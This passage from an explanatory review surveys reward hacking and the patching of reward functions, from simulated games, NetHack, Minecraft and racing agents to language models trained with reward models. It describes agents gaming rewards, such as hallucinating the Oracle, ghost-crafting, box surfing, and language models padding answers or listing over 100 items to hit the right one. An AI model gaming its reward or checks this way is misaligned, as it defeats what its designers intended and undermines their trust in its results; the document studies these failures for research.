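It is unclear which exploit came first. Dharna and colleagues write in one passage that the agents broke the simulator after the researchers had patched the shield exploit. But they also print an account by Foerster, who places the escape in the first experiments without reward shaping, when agents earned nothing for damaging shields. The case is therefore weak evidence that patching one exploit produced the other.

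The researchers stopped the escapes by changing the environment so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. They could instead have penalised the agents for each takeover, but the penalty would have had to outweigh the reward for the battles the AI won. Neither man mentions another exploit, but their accounts are short and may be incomplete.

### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment produced a longer sequence. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained a team of hiders and a team of seekers in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earn 1 point if they are all out of sight and lose 1 point if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. For the first 96 of the 240 steps, the seekers cannot move and neither team gains or loses points.

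In early versions, the playground had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, reports that hiders learned this only in rare cases. Both could be true if hiders rarely found the strategy but always won when they used it.

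The researchers put walls around the play area and subtracted 10 points when an agent went too far outside an 18-metre square. If this penalty applies at every step, it easily outweighs the benefit of leaving, because a hider gains at most 2 points per step by being hidden instead of seen.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in four settings without walls, and in two of them the hiders again ran away using boxes as shields. The researchers attribute this to the reduced variety of the training environments. They describe the penalty as a general rule of the game, so it probably applied here too. If it did, the hiders were running around inside the square, and the penalty limited how far they ran but did not stop the strategy.

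With the walls in place, the hiders learned to get rid of the ramps that seekers used to climb into the hiders' shelters. When they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The penalty for leaving the play area applied to agents but not to objects. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues also penalised both teams for taking objects outside. This looks like a patch for the ramp exploit, though they do not connect the two. In that version, the hiders protected themselves by pulling the ramp into their room before blocking the doors.

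The seekers' best-known trick took much longer to appear. After about 110 million episodes, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them in place. The researchers thought this would be the last new strategy. By 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulation let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent holding it.

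The surfing seekers did find the hiders, so the reward function was not at fault here. A designer could try to stop surfing by penalising it or by letting agents push only when their feet were on the ground. Baker and colleagues report doing neither. The hiders responded to the surfing by locking all the boxes before building their shelter. But teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time, and the hiders' reward kept falling.

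In another of their games, a penalty missed a behaviour because of when the penalty applied. Three hiders had to protect food from two seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. To keep the hiders near the food, the researchers subtracted 1 point when a hider got too close to the outer walls, but only after the preparation phase. During that phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and shut them in with boxes. This was a legitimate way to protect the food, but the penalty could not have discouraged it because the penalty was not yet in effect.

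OpenAI wrote in a blog post about the experiment that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. Changes to an environment can open new loopholes. The ramp trick depended on the walls that the researchers had built to stop the hiders from running away, and changes also opened loopholes in the naval war game that Lenat entered with Eurisko's help.

### What happens when the optimiser gets stronger?

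Each of these repairs was tested with a particular learning algorithm, trained for a particular time. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when a better optimiser is used with a flawed reward function. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and paired each proxy with a second reward function that represented the intended task. None of the proxies came from a series of patches, but several have faults that a patched reward could have, such as a penalty with too small a weight.

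The agents controlled some of the cars in traffic, set social distancing rules in a pandemic, gave insulin to a diabetic patient, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues trained each agent on the proxy and measured its return under both reward functions. They strengthened the optimiser mainly by using larger neural networks. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. The table shows how the return on the intended task changed as the networks grew.

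| Task | Fault in the proxy | Type of fault | Did the intended return fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Too narrow | Yes | Yes |
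| Pandemic | Health costs count too little | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty on shooting | Wrong measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Wrong measure | Yes | No |

The intended return fell for one of the four proxies with a wrong weight and for four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured it too narrowly. Nine hand-picked examples cannot establish a rule, but the pattern fits the theoretical result that an optimiser sacrifices whatever the proxy leaves out. A stronger optimiser may be less risky when the reward includes every relevant term with roughly the right weights than when it omits a term.

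The proxy that rewarded average speed shows how a sudden drop can happen. An agent controls cars that have to merge onto a busy highway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger ones learned to stop before the highway and stay there. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 cars on the highway travel at 30 metres per second if the merging car waits, and that all 21 travel at 27 if it merges. The average speed is 28.6 if the car waits, so waiting earns the higher proxy reward. But the passengers in the waiting car never arrive, and the average commuting time rises sharply.

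This change was a switch from one strategy to another. To a designer who tested only the smaller networks, both returns would have looked acceptable, and there would have been little warning of what a larger network would do. Pan and colleagues conclude that extending the trend from weaker agents does not catch every case of reward hacking.

The pandemic agents were less obviously wrong. When the proxy left out political cost, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, before many signs of infection were visible. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count the result as worse because early restrictions may provoke public unrest.

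Their judgement is even more debatable for the insulin agents. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the intended task as the cost of treatment, taking the view of a patient who cannot easily afford it. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment was still more expensive overall. Someone who cared only about the patient's health would have preferred these networks and counted four failures instead of five.

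Pan and colleagues also tested other ways of strengthening the optimiser. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the intended return and then lowered it, although larger networks had not caused a drop. In the traffic task, agents with finer control of their acceleration earned about the same proxy return but a lower intended return. In the pandemic task, more testing for infections gave the agents better information, but their intended return fell slightly. So a reward function that holds up under one way of strengthening the optimiser can fail under another.

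A stronger optimiser sometimes did better at the intended task. In Riverraid, that task was to score points, but the proxy rewarded survival and penalised shooting. Larger networks fired less but scored more, because they flew better and passed more checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

Dangerous proxies are hard to spot by checking whether they correlate with the intended return. In most of the cases where the intended return fell, the two were still positively correlated in the trained agents' behaviour. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a policy that people had checked. The detector that did best on the pandemic proxy ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for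 random guessing. On one of the traffic proxies, the same detector managed only 57 percent.

These experiments used small networks, and for one traffic proxy the checked policy had a single hidden layer of four units. The problem can appear at this scale, but the results do not show how often it affects much larger systems. The experiments also did not include a second round, in which designers repair the proxy and then strengthen the optimiser again. The 2025 work on repairing reward functions with feedback came closer to that test, and its results under longer training were mixed.

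### An imaginary Oracle and useless tools

In a later case from NetHack, a stronger search found an exploit that earlier methods had missed. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. They guided the search with a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in the game. Their agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, which nobody had achieved before.

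The researchers found that the agent had done this by staying on the first level and hunting a monster called a yellow mold. Eating the mold makes the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the environment counted the task as complete. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers suspect the language model's guidance let the agent explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game.

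The simplest repair would be to check the creature's actual identity instead of its appearance, but before this agent, designers had little reason to think the test needed repair. The case also shows that a reward given only for success can have a loophole, so designers cannot avoid exploits just by removing the shaping terms.

In Minecraft, a different starting policy avoided an exploit. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model to imitate people in online videos of the game, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to obtain particular items. The model found that if it clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory without being crafted or using up any materials. The model could not use the item, but it received the reward.

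This "ghost-crafting" stopped the agent from making progress, because it needed a real crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe and had only a ghost one. The researchers then started from a version of the model trained specifically on the first few minutes of human play, when people usually make tables and simple tools. Agents that started from this version did not get stuck this way. The researchers think this version was already more likely to craft items properly.

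Better search led to an exploit in NetHack, while a better starting policy avoided one in Minecraft. This may be because the exploits differ in how much reward they earn compared with the intended behaviour. A ghost table brings an immediate reward, but an agent that makes a real one can go on to earn rewards for better tools. Ghost-crafting was therefore a local optimum, and Dharna and colleagues suggest that agents abandon it once they reach the later rewards often enough.

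In NetHack, meeting an imaginary Oracle earned the same reward as meeting the real one and was much easier. An agent that could reach the real Oracle in well over 40 percent of attempts might have earned more by doing so, but no agent at the time could. A stronger optimiser therefore helps when the exploit scores worse than the intended behaviour and does harm when an undiscovered exploit scores better, and designers usually cannot tell in advance which case applies.

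### How often do patches simply work?

These cases don't show how often patches fail. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 stories because the behaviour was surprising, and Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. A designer who adds a penalty, retrains the agent and gets the intended behaviour has no reason to send in a story. If 950 of 1,000 patches worked, the 50 failures could still fill a collection of surprising results.

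Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, gives a more optimistic picture of his own field, evolutionary computation, which improves a population of candidate solutions by varying them at random and keeping those with the highest scores. The fitness function that assigns the scores plays the same role as a reward function. Lehman writes that reward hacking "is often solved through iteration", meaning that experimenters see an unwanted result and patch the fitness function. He adds that a patch may lead to a different exploit, which the experimenter must then patch too.

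Lehman's remark is an experienced researcher's judgement, not based on a count. He led an earlier collection of such stories and is one of Dharna's co-authors on the newer one. There, he and his colleagues advise designers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing. The two positions are compatible, since a patch may be good enough for an experiment and still fail when someone uses a stronger optimiser.

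Failures go unreported too. Lehman explains that experimenters tend to see a bad fitness function as their own mistake and usually correct it before the final experiment, so it never appears in the paper. Because published papers leave out many exploits and the collections leave out patches that worked without incident, nobody can estimate how often patches succeed by comparing the two.

Even Lehman's optimistic assessment depends on where the trial and error takes place. In a simulation, he notes, a failed attempt wastes little more than the experimenter's time and effort. When a robot learns in the real world, each round of patching takes longer and may damage the robot or its surroundings. To find out how often designers get the behaviour they want, researchers would have to record every attempt, including the successful and the uninteresting ones.

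## Does trial-and-error reward design converge on the intended task?

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning design a reward function for a small task, and recorded the reward functions that each person tried. The task has an exact measure of success, so the researchers could compute whether the best policy under a submitted reward function does the task.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

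The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. On each of 200 steps, the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it is not thirsty. On every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. A good agent eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back to the food.

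A reward function for this task assigns one number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. In that order, the exact measure of success is [0, 0, 1, 1], which rewards the agent whenever it is not hungry. All the available learning algorithms could learn from this reward, so nobody needed to add shaping.

The participants came from four US research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one a postdoctoral researcher. They had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The food and water moved each time someone trained a new agent, and the reward function had to work for every layout.

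Although shaping was unnecessary, 97 percent of the participants shaped their reward. They tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions. The best policy under a submitted reward function did the task as well as possible for 83 percent of the functions when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47 percent when they were as far apart as possible. The first 12 participants used a 6 × 6 grid, and 4 of them passed the test with this harder layout. Because they were struggling, the researchers switched to a 4 × 4 grid, where 10 of 18 passed.

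The results of trial and error were hard to interpret, because a better score after a change might only mean that the new layout was easier. Participants who had already found a reward function that fitted the task also typically kept editing it.

### Why one agent would never eat

Participant 25 submitted the rewards [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 to being both, which they considered worst. They gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty because they thought being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger.

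The best policy under this reward function is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent is then hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step, or about 60 points in an episode without discounting, but it scores 0 on the actual task.

The table shows why leaving the water isn't worthwhile. In it, an agent walks to food nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller grid, and gets there before it becomes thirsty. It can then eat for an average of nine steps before the step on which it becomes thirsty.

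| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward on the trip | Reward for drinking instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food | 9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Eating | 9 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| Eating as thirst arrives | 1 | −0.35 | 0.3 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9.0 | 2.7 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 | 8.7 |

Most trips would go worse than this, because the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9^9, or about 39 percent.

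If the designer makes the obvious patch, lowering the reward for being only hungry from 0.3 to 0, staying at the water is still better than making the trip. Drinking forever now earns nothing, but the trip earns 9 − 0.35 − 9 = −0.35 because the agent still has to walk back hungry and thirsty. The designer also has to reduce the penalty for being hungry and thirsty. If it is −0.1 instead of −1, the trip earns 7.75, which is enough to make up for the trips that thirst cuts short.

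Some participants noticed these effects. Participant 5 realised that the agent would incur the penalty on its way back to the water. Participant 23 saw that a positive reward for being only hungry encourages the agent to stay at the water and collect that reward, but still submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. Compared with an agent that stays at the water and drinks, one that reaches the food gains 0.5 on each of nine steps, or 4.5 in total, and loses 0.55 on each step back. Its total loss on the walk back is 1.65 if the food is three steps away and 4.95 if it is nine steps away. The reward function therefore works in the easy layout and fails in the hard one, as Booth and colleagues also found.

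They trace such errors mainly to a misunderstanding of what a reward does. Designers rate how good it is to be in a single state, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. In the study, 83 percent of participants rated states this way, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up. A designer who rates states one at a time will probably choose the next patch the same way, and may not see why that patch failed.

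### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A reward function can also work well for reasons that have little to do with the task. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it beats another in the designer's test set-up but does worse across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments.

To check whether participants had rejected better reward functions than the ones they submitted, the researchers retrained agents on every reward function that participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried more than one reward function and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 (68 percent) had rejected a reward function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. With DDQN, one of the three algorithms, a reward function that participant 20 rejected kept the agent fed for about 28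 steps per episode during training, compared with 0.2 steps for the one participant 20 submitted.

The 68 percent figure depends on a generous definition. A rejected reward function counted as clearly better if it added 4 fed steps to a 200-step episode with just one of the three algorithms. The result shows that participants' choices often did not carry over to another algorithm, but many may still have been reasonable.

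The researchers also tested the problem without human designers. They gave each of the four numbers a value between −1 and 1 from a short list and excluded combinations that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained agents on each one with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return of every action, and ranked the reward functions by how long the agents were fed during training. They repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates (how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates). To compare algorithms, they used 107 reward functions that participants had written.

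The table gives the rank correlation between pairs of set-ups. The correlation is 1 if both produce the same ranking and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Reward functions | Set-ups compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
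| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that two set-ups rank a pair of reward functions in the same order 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. PPO and A2C had the most similar rankings and were the only two algorithms with the same best reward function, [0, 0, 1, 1], which is the exact measure of success.

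Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the researchers trained only ten agents on each reward function. But the most extreme differences persisted when they repeated those experiments many more times. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents were fed for about 47 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 6 at 0.99.

These rankings also reflect how quickly agents learn. A reward function whose best policy is the intended one can rank low because agents learn from it slowly. So a better result after a patch may only show that the new reward suits the current algorithm, and the improvement may disappear if the designer later changes the algorithm.

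### How far the study carries

The participants used trial and error, which is the usual method. In Booth and colleagues' survey, 92 percent of 24 practitioners had used it for their most recent reward function. But the study covered one small task, gave participants only an hour and relied heavily on students. Engineers with weeks to spend would probably find more of their mistakes. The study also had no comparison group using another method, so it can't show that trial and error caused the errors.

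The participants had one advantage over most designers because they knew the exact measure of success and could have used it as the reward. Someone who wants a robot to walk normally, for example, has no such measure.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Researchers with more time make related mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, and studied ten of them in detail with help from their authors. They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

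| Check | What goes wrong | Result for the driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for how to drive can change the best policy | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping |
| Order of outcomes | A worse trip earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 gave a crash a higher return than staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts too many crashes | All 9 accepted more than a drunk teenager causes |
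| Learnable loopholes | The reward encourages an unwanted habit | No blatant case; one car kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores something people want | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count; collisions and repair costs overlap |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning fits the reward to one set-up | All 8 that described their process |
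| Incomplete description | The paper omits details of the task | 9 of 10 |

Knox illustrates the second check with a car that earns 1 point for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash. If it crashes after four stretches, its return is 3. A parked car has a return of 0, so a drive that is certain to end in a crash scores higher than staying parked.

The third check asks how often a car could crash before its expected return fell to that of a parked car. If p is the chance of arriving safely, the break-even point is where

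G(parked) = p·G(arrive) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

*Reward (Mis)design* converts p into kilometres per crash and compares the result with US accident figures. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 to 17 are estimated to. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

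The same test works on newer rewards. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives simulated cars 1 point for reaching their goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision. If a crash ended the trip, the break-even value of p would be 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.43, so a car that crashed on 57 percent of its trips would score as well as a parked one. In this simulator, though, cars can continue after a collision, and one that hits something once and still reaches its goal earns 0.25, more than a parked car.

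One argument for such low penalties is that an agent crashes often early in training, so a realistic penalty could teach it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" suggests that blatant loopholes were absent from the reward functions it reviewed because designers would have noticed them during tuning and adjusted the reward. Tuning is less likely to correct a crash penalty that is too small. If the trained car usually reaches its destination, its designers have no reason to check whether a crash would have earned more than staying parked.

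Knox and colleagues still accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may use it to tune a shaping reward that they keep separate from the true reward. They may also revise the true reward when a trained agent's behaviour changes their understanding of what they want, but only to match that new understanding. A patch for a newly noticed harm could fit the second case, but a change that merely makes the current algorithm perform better would not.

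Applying the eight checks takes judgement. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, and described searching for loopholes by hand as impractical in such a complex domain.

### Teaching a racing car manners

Hand-tuned penalties can also work. Sony AI built the agent Gran Turismo Sophy to race expert players in the driving game Gran Turismo Sport. Racing drivers have to respect imprecisely defined rules of sportsmanship, and human stewards decide which collisions deserve a penalty. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a hand-tuned weighted sum of reward terms.

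The team began with a reward for progress along the track and penalties for leaving the course, hitting a wall or losing grip. Behind a fast opponent, the agent learned to follow it and collect the progress reward without risking a collision. The team therefore added a bonus for gaining ground on an opponent. They paired it with an equal penalty for falling back, so that the agent couldn't earn points by passing the same car repeatedly, the way the bicycle agent had earned them by riding in circles.

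Collisions were harder to penalise because the game reports that two cars have touched, but not who was at fault. The team tried penalties that accounted for blame, but as their model of blame became more accurate, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. The team went back to penalising the agent for every collision, whoever caused it, with extra penalties for contact that stewards would probably consider unacceptable.

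On Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, a larger penalty for all collisions made the agent very timid. The team instead added a narrower penalty for unsporting collisions, such as hitting an opponent from behind on a straight. The designer of the five-gait robot faced the same choice between a broad and a narrow penalty for hopping.

In July 2021, a team of four Sophy agents lost to four of the world's best players, 86 points to 70. In October, the agents won the rematch 104 to 52. The researchers had made only small changes to the reward, but they had also improved the training, enlarged the network and changed the mix of opponents, so the improvement did not come from the reward alone. The penalties still mattered. When the researchers removed parts of them in a separate test, the agent became notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers found it much too unsportsmanlike.

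Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On* describes a week in which the team redesigned the reward parameters, trained new agents and tested them. Wurman says on the Gran Turismo website that the team underestimated how hard it would be to keep the agents from being too aggressive or too timid. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the team tried many variations of the reward, then used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres. One agent still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, though it went on to win. The agents also received two penalties for excessive contact in that race.

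To pick the final policy, the team saved policies throughout training and tested them in races rather than relying on the reward. A committee chose the most competitive and best-behaved ones, and test drivers then raced against them. This process gave the designers a check on sportsmanship independent of the reward function, so the October result shows that the reward could produce a well-mannered policy, but not that its highest-scoring policy was well mannered.

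Later racing agents reuse some of these terms. The reward in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) includes a penalty to stop the agent from using collisions with barriers to change direction quickly.

### Can a language model do the revising?

A program can try far more reward functions than a person. Eureka, a system from 2023, uses a language model to write and revise them. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, place it in a family of methods that work roughly as follows:

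1. A language model reads a description of the task and the code of the environment, and writes several reward functions.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
3. A fitness measure, which people have to supply, scores the policies.
4. The language model receives the best reward function and its results, and writes improved versions.

Eureka's search can only converge on what its fitness measure rewards, although the paper presents the method as "human-level reward design". If that measure were distance travelled, Eureka would favour reward functions that taught the five-gait robot to slide on its back. This is not a problem when the fitness measure captures the task exactly, as in Hungry Thirsty. For racing etiquette, Ma and colleagues argue that designing the fitness measure is not necessarily easier than designing the reward.

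Their own system for Gran Turismo 7 therefore has no fitness measure. A person describes the task in words: win races, obey the rules and be a good sport. In each of four rounds, a language model writes ten reward functions, and the system trains agents on five of them. A second model, which can interpret video, compares the agents in pairs to choose the best. A person then comments on that agent's driving, and the language model uses the comments in the next round.

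The researchers ran this system ten times, along with two simpler versions. They disqualified final agents that spent more time in contact with other cars or off the course than the worst of five Sophy agents.

| Version | Agents within the limits | Better average finish than Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
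| Several rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

With only ten runs of each version, the difference between 8 and 10 could be chance. The drop to 3 without human comments is much less likely to be. Ma and colleagues attribute it mostly to agents that exceeded the limits on contact and time off the course. The comparisons between agents were less of a problem, because the model that watched the races agreed with human judges 74 percent of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 79 percent of the time.

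One of the researchers supplied all the human comments, and the experiment used one car on one track. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and newer models may need less help.

The reward functions in the search were also less varied than their number suggests. When the researchers readjusted the weights of the others to match the system's best reward function, they became almost perfectly correlated with it. Such a search may balance known terms better and still omit a term the task needs.

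Even the final evaluation needed something like a patch. To identify bad driving, Ma and colleagues had to count time off the course as well as time in contact with other cars, because some agents gained an unfair advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. An automatic search that judged agents only by finishing position and contact would have favoured the shortcuts.

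## Does the same cycle appear when language models are trained?

Designers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and they patch rewards much as robot designers do. The language model is the policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. The model typically receives a single, undiscounted reward at the end of the episode.

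For open-ended requests, the reward usually comes from a second neural network, called a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model is trained to score the preferred answers higher. For maths and programming, an automatic check can supply the reward by comparing the final answer with the right one or by running unit tests, which call the code with known inputs and inspect the results. Both kinds of reward are proxies for the quality of an answer. A reward model may give high scores for features that merely tend to accompany good answers, and unit tests cover only the cases that somebody wrote down.

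### Penalties for long answers

By 2024, researchers had found that reward models tended to favour long answers and that language models trained on their scores became wordier, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reward Bias Substitution*. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes this to accidental correlations in the reward models' training data. The simplest patch is to subtract a small amount of reward for every token.

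Automatic checks can encourage length too. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that learned to answer medical questions with a list. Some wrote lists of more than 100 items, which made them likely to include the right answer. The researchers then reduced the reward as the list grew.

Length penalties now come in many forms. Yang and colleagues describe one method that gives no reward to answers longer than a cutoff and lowers the cutoff with each training round. Another increases the penalty gradually once an answer passes a threshold. A third raises the penalty weight during training when answers exceed a target length and lowers it when they are shorter.

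A fixed charge per token is harder on difficult problems, which need longer answers. *ERR+* (2026) therefore compares each answer only with other answers to the same question. If L is an answer's length, μ the group's average length and σ its standard deviation, the length score is

tanh(−k(L − μ)/σ)

where k sets how sensitive the score is. The score is positive for shorter-than-average answers and always lies between −1 and 1, so one enormously long answer cannot swamp the differences between the others. On its own, this formula would also reward short wrong answers. *ERR+* gives the length bonus asymmetrically so that wrong answers cannot collect it. This closes a loophole in the patch before any model has used it, like the absolute value in the penalty on a legged robot's mechanical work.

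Shorter answers can also be less accurate. *Length Value Model* (2026) compares a model with a version trained under a length penalty on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The average answer shrank from 6,595 tokens to 5,599, and accuracy fell from 60 to 51 percent. The two accuracy figures come from different test protocols, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. The drop also does not imply a new exploit, since the model may have had less room to work through the problems.

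Yang and colleagues warn that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, lists some typical failures. A model rewarded for length, keywords or format may repeat itself endlessly. The collection suggests penalizing repetition, capping the reward for length, and setting a stronger limit on how far training may move the model from its starting point. In another failure, the reward for correct formatting reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero.

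### What changed when the answers got shorter

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether a length penalty pushes a model towards some other fault. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the reward

R = R_model − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

where R_model is the reward model's score. They used penalty weights λ of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. At the largest weight, an answer of 200 tokens loses 16 points.

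| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

In the third row, a value of 1 would be perfect and 0.5 would be no better than chance. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. A designer who checked only answer length and the multiple-choice score would have concluded that the patch had worked.

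Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". They explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes up tokens, and that reward models already tend to favour confident answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had measured this preference for confidence in *One Bias After Another*. Putting a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers reduced five reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer by an average of 22.6 percent. The preference therefore existed before anyone penalised length, just as the five-gait robot could already knee-shuffle before anyone penalised sliding.

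The rise in stated confidence is small, though, and the experiment does not show that it caused the drop in accuracy. Shorter answers may have lowered accuracy directly. The experiment also covers only one small language model and one reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues also checked for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found no significant change. They had reason to expect an increase, because a length penalty might have favoured sycophantic answers. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people describing a personal conflict, those that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

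Correcting the reward model itself can also go too far. Developers of several recent reward models chose their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues tested such models on school maths problems, using a wrong answer of ordinary length, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to about 480 words. An older reward model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one more reliably when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models showed the opposite bias, and could prefer a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

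Designers corrected a bias toward long responses, and other researchers then found reward models with a bias toward short ones. These results come from different projects, so they do not form a single chain of patches.

### Why a standard benchmark can miss the new fault

Designers often test a repaired reward model on a fixed collection of answers, to see whether it ranks good ones above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a collection can show whether a repair will succeed. They distinguish these outcomes after the language model has trained on the repaired reward:

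| True quality of the answers | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The proof keeps the collection, the reward model and the repair the same, and changes only the language model from which training starts. Different starting models can end up writing different kinds of answers, so the same repair can succeed with one model and cause a substitution or an overcorrection with another, while the benchmark score stays the same. Even a benchmark that included the true quality of every stored answer could not distinguish these cases, because the trained model's answers may not resemble the stored ones.

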